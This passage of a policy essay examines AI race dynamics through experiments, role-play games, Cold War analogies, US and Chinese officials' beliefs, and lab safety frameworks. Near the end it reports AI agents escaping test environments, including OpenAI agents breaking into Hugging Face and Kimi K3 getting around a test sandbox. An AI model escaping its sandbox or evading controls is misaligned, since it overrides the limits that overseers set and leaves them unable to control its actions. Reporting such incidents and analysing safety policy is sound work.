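Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting any data: people would play Safe more often under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, and their general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict their moves. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time under both caps, and appetite for risk made no detectable difference. A third group, which the researchers added later with a 10 per cent cap, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

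They then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. An exploratory search of this kind is more likely to turn up a coincidence than a test fixed in advance. The clearest pattern was that players chose Unsafe more often if their opponent had just done so. In the two fullest versions of the statistical model, the coefficients for the opponent's last move are 0.61 and 0.64, which means that the odds of an Unsafe choice nearly doubled. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time. (Both figures are for players who had just played Safe themselves.)

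The effect looks weaker in the type of model the researchers preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. The coefficient in that model is 0.28, an increase of about a third in the odds, and is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

The paper's evidence on falling behind, the subject of its title, is thinner. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was significant in only one of the two fullest versions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

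Even the finding about copying doesn't establish cause and effect. Both players' moves depend on everything that has already happened in their race, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the coefficients as the effect of one move on the next. Everyone in the experiment also had a rival, so the results can't show how much risk people would have taken without one.

The screen showed each player the opponent's last move and accumulated risk, so nobody could mistake a careful opponent for a reckless one. A questionnaire at the end asked players whether they had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often. Their answers would be more directly relevant to the argument, but the researchers plan to leave them out of the public data.

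A setback in this race also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players had to worry only about losing, not about a rival's carelessness making their own care futile. They were also members of the public playing for a few pounds, whereas an official or laboratory head would have advisers, rules and a reputation to consider. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people who watch a competitor gain ground by taking risks often take risks themselves.

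### Playing at governments and laboratories

Role-playing exercises are less controlled, but their players are often closer to the field and must guess what their rivals are hiding. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. They compete to build an AI system that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

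In each turn, every team commits to its actions before learning what the others have done. It can take two policy actions that it devises itself, such as proposing a treaty or hacking a competitor, and it chooses which research to pursue, including safety research. It can keep its policy actions, its research choices or both secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and a dice roll usually determines whether the final system is safe.

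When all research was public, the companies in the games almost always ended up racing. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it in their own research. Near the end, they hurried to fill in the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the final system the option to delay. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to accept. Players in some games paused development at an earlier stage, and those games tended to end better.

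Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. In one example of the tactics players used, Microsoft signs a treaty that forbids advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret.

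A careless rival did not always lead others to be careless too. When two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, the Chinese side sometimes attacked to stop them. The two-country games in which each side can only be careful or cut corners don't include that response, although the same belief can lead to it. A government that thinks its rival is about to release something dangerous may decide to prevent the release.

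Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that players portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either government. This is evidence about the players, who came mostly from Europe and the United States, and not about China. Still, the companies raced even in games where the Chinese government took safety seriously.

In at least ten of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and AI companies hosted four games. But the findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who wrote reports on only 17 of the games soon after playing them. The same three helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the paper. Some of the racing comes from the game's design, because they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality and set up the game so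 that companies would race ahead unless governments stepped in.

The facilitators did not vary what teams knew about their rivals' safety work, so the exercise can't show whether reassurance would have changed anyone's behaviour. A simple way to test this would be to run the same scenario twice, once with an inspector's report on the other side's testing and once without.

### Would voters give up safeguards?

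Fear of a reckless rival might also weaken safety rules through public opinion. If voters stop supporting such rules when they hear that China has none, a government that wants to repeal its own rules will find that easier to do.

A survey experiment could test this directly. Researchers would randomly assign American respondents to read about either safety requirements that China imposes or ones that it lacks, with accurate information in both cases. They would then ask everyone whether they support mandatory testing in the United States. Because the groups are random, a difference in support would show the effect of the information. No published study of this kind seems to exist.

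The closest evidence is a conjoint experiment in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents chose between policies whose features were varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. People in all seven countries put safety first. Those who saw AI as a high risk, and those who knew more about it, were more likely to support regulation.

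Someone who prefers safety to innovation may still put winning ahead of safety, though. They may accept slower progress in general but object to rules that bind only their own country. Support for international rules is consistent with that attitude, but it could also simply reflect a belief that AI crosses borders.

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union may have broken its promise to give up biological weapons because it thought the United States was breaking the same promise. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up offensive biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. In April 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for on-site inspections.

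According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. The programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975, when the convention came into force. It eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that could together begin producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to.

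American agencies had given Soviet leaders reason to suspect cheating. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) named Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general working for the Americans, as one of the channels. He also asked whether US intelligence had been too clever.

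How much this mattered is disputed, even between works by the same historians. In the standard history of the programme, published in 2012, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme, and that belief partly drove the Soviet one. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a more specific claim from the same book, that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so.

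Two years later, in written testimony to Congress, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former members of the Politburo's staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. He added that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, although papers from those years are weak evidence about a choice Soviet leaders made in 1971.

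These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Even without a double agent, Soviet leaders could have thought that the Americans were cheating. A belief that played no part in the original decision could still have led officials to produce more of one weapon later.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, puts more weight on politics inside the Soviet Union. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. His colleagues credited him with saying that the party leadership would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". (Zilinskas allows that the line may be apocryphal.)

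A defector from the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, had heard from friends about a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov urged the leadership to use the new biotechnology for weapons. Zilinskas infers that Ovchinnikov could have argued that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to create new pathogens. If so, fear of the Americans was partly an argument for funding. OpenAI reportedly used the tale of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in a similar way in 2017. The military's General Staff, which had the final say, was worried about both the United States, which it judged to be well ahead militarily, and China, whose troops had fought Soviet ones on the border in 1969.

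The programme's longer history also suggests that it did not depend on a belief in American cheating. When it began in 1928, no other country had such a programme, according to Leitenberg. Between 1971 and 1992, Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, yet the Soviet one continued. Perhaps Soviet leaders would have continued the programme whatever they believed about the Americans, or perhaps they took the lack of evidence as a sign that the Americans were hiding theirs well. Soviet documents on the programme are still classified, so historians can't say with much confidence which explanation is right.

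It's also unclear what Soviet leaders would have done if they had been certain that the Americans were honest. They might have disarmed too, or found cheating more attractive because it would have left them as the only side with the weapons.

Rival governments also could not easily learn the truth by asking. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister on as many as fifteen occasions to close the Soviet biological weapons programme. Gorbachev knew that it existed and repeatedly denied it. His own military officials habitually lied to him and the Politburo. A head of government's assurance about the country's laboratories can therefore be false because the leader is lying, has been misled, or both.

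The Soviet Union also used deception. Zilinskas describes how it led senior American officials to worry about Soviet superiority in chemical weapons, even though Soviet military planners seem to have given these weapons only a minor role. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, later said that his country could not concede superiority to the United States even in this secondary field, and so had matched everything the Americans had. This was straightforward matching, but the American arsenal really existed.

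### The missile gap

The missile gap shows what can happen when one side learns that it was wrong about the other. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans came to believe it was also pulling ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet missile production. American intelligence estimates of the late 1950s allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the need to close the gap.

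The United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite in August 1960. By September 1961, an American intelligence estimate drawing on far more photographs put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was ahead, and Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, said so publicly that October.

Fear of Soviet missiles does not seem to have been the only cause of the American build-up, which continued after the photographs and the September estimate. In the spring of 1961, Kennedy sped up the Polaris submarine programme and expanded production capacity for the land-based Minuteman missile, after his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that there was no missile gap. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 Polaris missiles.

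McNamara gave one explanation in a speech that year, saying that the United States would not have needed to build so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. On this account, the correction didn't go far enough, because satellites could count the missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961 but not those it might build over the next five years. The Pentagon had prepared for the possibility that it would build a great many. American officials might face the same difficulty with an accurate report on how a Chinese laboratory tests its current models, since they would learn little from it about how the laboratory will test the next ones.

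Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) explains the missile numbers mainly by domestic politics. Kennedy had made campaign promises, Congress favoured more missiles, and the Air Force wanted far more Minutemen than it got, so the figure of 1,000 was largely the result of bargaining. Christopher Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) stresses that Kennedy's complaint about missiles was part of a wider attack on President Eisenhower's tight budgets and their economic effects. That attack did not depend on how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

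Historians also disagree about whether Kennedy believed in the missile gap. Intelligence officials briefed him during the campaign, and some historians think he had heard enough by then to doubt it. Others point out that the estimates were still uncertain and that the armed services disagreed, with the Air Force giving much higher figures than the Army and Navy.

The correction may even have increased the danger for a time. Soviet leaders already knew they were behind, but now they knew the Americans knew it too. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which put much of the United States within their range. Some historians see this chiefly as a cheap way to repair the imbalance Gilpatric had announced, while others think Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

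## What Americans believe about Chinese safety, and what they did about it

In an interview broadcast by CBS on 8 November 2026, Ross Douthat asked President Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead of China. Trump said the risks were manageable. He didn't mind guardrails, he said, but he did not want regulations that would put the country in "a deep second position" (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He added, "And China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

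Douthat objected that Beijing did have the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump replied that whatever President Xi says is law there (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). Trump had made the same point to Fox News in September, saying that "President Xi is the guardrail" and "you can do anything in China" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*).

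Trump seems to use "no guardrails" partly to mean that no law binds China's leader, which is different from accusing China of carelessness. A leader with no legal limits could order every laboratory in the country to stop and test its models. Whether Xi has ordered anything like that is a question of fact, and Trump mentioned no Chinese rule, test or laboratory in these remarks.

At other times that autumn, Trump described China as moving fast or hinted that it was behind the warnings about AI. Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) reports that he told Time magazine in late September that China "wants every data center you're going to have". The same month, he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and said AI's critics were playing into the hands of people who didn't want the technology to succeed, possibly including China.

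Trump's view of China stayed the same that autumn, but his tone on regulation softened. In the Time interview he said the Justice Department and the FBI were the only guardrails the industry needed. Six weeks later he said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety. The election result might explain the shift, but nothing he said about China does. The shift may also be small, since he still expected the Justice Department to manage the risk and, according to Lautier, he objects to any guardrail that has already been written.

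### Officials, senators and companies

Vice-President JD Vance made a different complaint at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He told the governments there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also warned them against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, which he said would try to infiltrate their information systems. He didn't name China, though he clearly had it in mind, and his argument did not depend on how Chinese developers test their models. He thought dependence on China would be dangerous, and that belief makes losing the race look worse. In the invented race, a country that feared losing more would cut corners at a lower level of suspicion about its rival. Hostility can therefore weaken safety even when nobody has mentioned China's safety practices.

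At a hearing he chaired in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to saddle developers with European-style regulation. But distrust of China doesn't always lead politicians to oppose regulation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut American AI off from China. That September, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory federal testing programme for advanced AI.

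Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to calling China insincere. Transformer reports that after Senator Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. On that view, a Chinese proposal is dangerous because it comes from China, largely regardless of its content.

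Companies have mostly cited China in arguments about speed and power. OpenAI's submission to the White House on its 2025 AI plan mentions China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's account, invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for government and relax copyright limits on training data. None of these requests depends on how Chinese laboratories test their models. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. His firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China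 to gain global AI superiority".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek was careless about safety and cited a test as evidence. In February 2025 he said on the podcast *ChinaTalk* that, of all the models Anthropic had tested, DeepSeek's was the worst at withholding information about biological weapons. He added that he didn't think the model was dangerous yet. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and was lobbying for tighter chip controls, so he had an interest in the result, but other laboratories could repeat the test.

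Good news about Chinese safety would address Amodei's complaint and perhaps part of Trump's, but not most of the others. Someone who fears Chinese spending or dominance has no reason to worry less on learning that DeepSeek tests its models for biological risks.

### What happened to the rules

The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the company famous. David Sacks then said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 can hardly have prompted a decision the party had already made, but in this case the comparison with China helped to justify it.

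The events of late 2025 fit the argument better. On 19 November Trump wrote on social media that overregulation by the states was threatening AI investment and that China could "easily catch" the United States unless Congress set a single federal standard. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) describes his argument as a warning that China could gain both by moving faster and by having lighter barriers. The next month he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, including California's, in court, and asking Sacks to prepare a federal law to replace them.

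Within a few weeks, Trump stated a belief about China, concluded from it that American rules would make the United States lose its lead, and acted against those rules. But he also complained in the same message about "woke AI" and the cost to the economy, and either complaint could have led him to sign the order.

It's also unclear how much any actual standard was weakened. An executive order does not by itself cancel a state law, and at least one of the laws at risk still affected what a leading company published. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

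The administration's policy on chips gives another reason to doubt that fear of losing the lead drives its view of regulation. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, Sacks among them, have also tried to loosen controls on selling chips to China. Those sales would reduce the American lead far more than any safety bill would. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, about 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with the chip sales then under discussion.

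Sacks answers this by defining winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", so selling chips to China counts as progress. That may be a reasonable view of trade, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country can't spare a few weeks for testing. A short delay before releasing a model matters much less in a race for market share over many years than in a sprint to AGI.

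### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

Company policies are firmer evidence than speeches because anyone can compare versions. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and described what it might do if a competitor was careless.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Under a section headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may then make the change only if it:

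- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues in its company policy that a careless release elsewhere raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is the argument that a rival's carelessness makes one's own care futile. OpenAI doesn't mention losing customers or a lead.

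The clause is narrower than the general argument about perceived recklessness. Suspicion alone cannot trigger it, and the last condition should stop the two sides from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally able model that blocks only 40 per cent. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 50 per cent. If the rival had the same clause, it could not use it to justify going below 40 per cent, because OpenAI would still be more careful.

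The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once anyone can get dangerous help from the rival's model, a second model that gives the same help may add little risk, so OpenAI could easily meet the condition in the very situation the clause describes. If several developers reasoned this way in turn, each could truthfully say that it had added little, but together they might add a lot. OpenAI would also struggle to confirm anything about a system kept inside a laboratory, whether in Hangzhou or San Francisco, though it can test a model that a competitor has released.

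OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. OpenAI's leaders then make the final decision. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much weight that factor had in a particular case. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the document doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular safeguard. If they are right, OpenAI could relax its standards without a special clause allowing it to.

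Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the competitor clause. But the same revision included another change that officially had nothing to do with competitors. OpenAI stopped using the framework to track how persuasive its models were, saying that persuasion risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

The April 2025 text still seems to be in force. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, and applying tougher safeguards than before (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement or announced any adjustment under the clause by mid-November.

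The clause could soon be tested. *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. If Chinese models trail by four to nine months in hacking, as they do in general ability, one could reach that level between January and June 2027. It may take longer, since Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading American models on browser vulnerabilities. If a Chinese model at that level were open-weight, anyone could remove its safeguards, and OpenAI would have to decide whether the clause applied.

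### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI starts with its safeguards in place and can lower them only after a confirmed event, whereas Google DeepMind could decline to adopt its safeguards without showing that anyone had done anything dangerous.

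In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic wrote that it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. That is perhaps the closest any of the three has come to putting a reckless country into its rules, though Anthropic named no country. In the October 2024 version, it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and promised that it would then press the US government to regulate.

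The policy's central pledge was that Anthropic would stop training more powerful models if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and would wait until the safeguards were adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do together, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

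Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act, that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic based its argument about pace on competitors in general, not on China.

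Anthropic's new position partly resembles that of the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*, which takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic still tests its models and publishes the results, but its willingness to stop has come to depend partly on how close its rivals are.

Of all the American decisions discussed here, this one fits the argument best, because Anthropic weakened a written standard on a known date and gave the conduct of others as a reason. But this doesn't show that the others were Chinese. American companies lead the field, so a developer worried about being overtaken during a pause would have to worry about OpenAI or Google before any Chinese company.

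### Competition at home

Reports of rushed testing at American companies also point to competition at home. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google hurried to produce a rival called Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees thought the company was giving ethics a lower priority to keep up. In 2024 OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen, according to employees who spoke to the Washington Post. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

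The Financial Times published the broadest account in April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that testers now had days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. People with knowledge of the matter blamed competitive pressure. The competitors named in the report were Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework appeared soon after these reports.

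OpenAI's explanation was that automation had made its tests more efficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of the new framework, says that models now improve more often, so OpenAI has built automated tests that can keep up, while keeping slower examinations by experts. Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, but an automated test that takes a few days could miss any dangers that emerge only after two months of human effort.

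None of these reports gives Chinese competition as the main cause. Most of the staff were anonymous, and they would naturally notice an approaching launch date more than any fears their leaders had about China. Still, they were closer to the decisions than anyone making speeches about China.

At least one case points the other way. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its own releases. A Chinese model had changed an American company's timetable, or at least what its chief executive said about it. But Altman was reacting to a good and cheap model, not to a lack of testing behind it, and an earlier release doesn't necessarily mean less testing if the model was ready.

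Competition at home therefore explains more of the haste inside companies than beliefs about China do. Those beliefs may matter more by keeping the government from slowing all the companies down together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each accept an extra month of testing much more easily if the law required it of all three, since none would lose ground to the others. The standard objection to such a law is that China would catch up. An official who opposes the law for this reason leaves the companies racing one another, even if nobody at them thinks about Chinese laboratories. In Gan's simulation a common rule removed most of the danger, but all the racing laboratories were American.

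### The American case for slowing down

Amodei argues for such coordination in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposes that laboratories let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments then cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman and Musk joined the call.

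The essay came seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but the two positions are compatible. In an assurance game, a company can sensibly refuse to be careful alone and still want everyone to be careful together. Amodei would limit any slowdown to the size of the lead over China, and that limit applies to American companies as a group. A single company that delayed by three months might fall behind its American competitors, because the gap between them is often much smaller than that. So the companies can use the lead over China to slow down only if they agree to do it together.

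Amodei doesn't assume that Chinese developers are careless. His limit depends only on how fast they are, so evidence about their safety wouldn't change it, though an agreement that slowed both countries would remove it. Companies have still shown that they can slow down somewhat despite competition from China. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and later held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

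Scott Alexander thinks that safety rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would cost little compared with training a model. These bills require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, have budgets he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the figure closer to 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for the demands he expects next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

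Alexander then compares this with America's advantage in computing power, which he estimates at ten to one. An extra 2 per cent on costs would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He worries more about rules on how businesses use AI, because he expects China to compete mainly on applications. His example is a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and companies to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year.

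OpenAI's experience suggests that his estimate is too low for the most capable models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If all American computing carried that overhead, a tenfold advantage would fall to roughly 8.3-fold. That is still a large advantage, so his conclusion holds even if his estimate is off by this much. He concedes, however, that ten rules that each added 10 per cent might decide a close race.

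Time is a bigger problem for Alexander's argument than money. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years, but the measured lead is four to nine months. One more month of testing might cost very little money and still use up a seventh of a seven-month lead, but only if all other work stopped in the meantime. A company can keep training its next model while it tests a finished one, in which case customers wait a month but research is delayed much less. Pausing training would delay research more, as would limiting the use of a new model to speed up research inside the company. The bills Alexander considers don't require either.

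He also doubts that safety rules would slow the United States relative to China. Rules that make companies guard their models against theft also keep out Chinese spies, and requiring chips to be tracked would make them harder to smuggle. A modest law now might keep lawmakers from passing one in a panic after an accident. Finally, he thinks people in China are debating whether the country can put safety first without losing to America, and that if the United States were visibly careful, advocates of safety there would find it easier to make their case.

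## What Chinese officials and firms believe about American safety, and what they did about it

Alexander hopes that visible American caution would help safety advocates in China, which depends on people there caring how careful American developers are. Some do, but Chinese officials complain less about American carelessness than about how powerful American models have become and what American safety proposals would do to China.

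What a complaint about American safety shows depends on who makes it. A minister's signed article is good evidence of what the government wants its own officials to worry about. State newspapers print what the Communist Party wants readers to hear, and some are written mainly for foreigners. Scholars are freer to disagree, within limits, and a few advise the government.

### Powerful models behind closed doors

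On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of China's intelligence and secret-police agency, the Ministry of State Security, published an article on the risks of AI in the magazine of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks automatically, and that this put China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk.

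Chen was complaining about what the two models can do, not about how Anthropic and OpenAI had tested them, and he didn't claim that anyone had used the models against China. A thoroughly tested Mythos wouldn't reassure him, because it would be more likely to do what an American operator wanted.

He did object to American secrecy, but mainly because it keeps technology from others. He accused unnamed countries of using export controls, industry standards and "closed-source ecosystems" to hold back their competitors, a passage that the Singapore newspaper behind Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* takes as criticism of the United States. (Closed-source models, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, are the opposite of open-weight ones.)

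The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has come closer to complaining about safety by calling on American firms to disclose the risks of their systems. But someone can ask for disclosure without thinking a company is careless. Amodei, for example, runs an American laboratory and wants independent evaluators inside such laboratories.

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this in July, when they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If Wang had OpenAI in mind, the warning reflected a belief about American safety that was based on a real failure. But Wang may also have been thinking of Chinese models, since Kimi K3 had recently got around the restrictions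 of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

In response, Chen called for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster legislation on how companies develop and use AI, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wanted more research on chips and software. Unlike a player in the two-country games, a government that shares Chen's worries can regulate its own companies more tightly while trying to build something as capable as Mythos.

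Much of what China's top spy chief means by AI safety is the security of the Communist Party. The first of the six risks he listed was that "hostile forces" would use fake videos and automated accounts to stir up opposition. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, said that Beijing was treating its AI talks with the United States as a matter of rivalry and would never trade political security for an international agreement.

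### The Geneva talks

Chinese suspicion of American safety proposals is older than Mythos. At their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, Presidents Biden and Xi authorised talks on the dangers of AI, which took place in Geneva the following May. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the Americans brought some of their most technical people, while the Chinese delegation focused more on foreign affairs. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

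Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". Another explanation he gave was that Chinese officials took the idea of AGI less seriously than Americans did, so loss of control seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

The explanations call for different remedies. Relaxing the chip controls might have reassured Chinese officials if they feared a trap, but a frightening demonstration would have done more if they thought the danger was remote. Mythos may have been that demonstration, but Matt Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that he had heard conflicting accounts of how officials reacted. Some of his contacts found them shaken and keen to talk, while others found them treating it as a familiar kind of cyber problem.

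These accounts of Geneva all come from Americans, who had an interest in blaming Chinese suspicion for talks that went badly. Still, Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious. The United States was now proposing restraint for the sake of safety, but it had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022 for other reasons.

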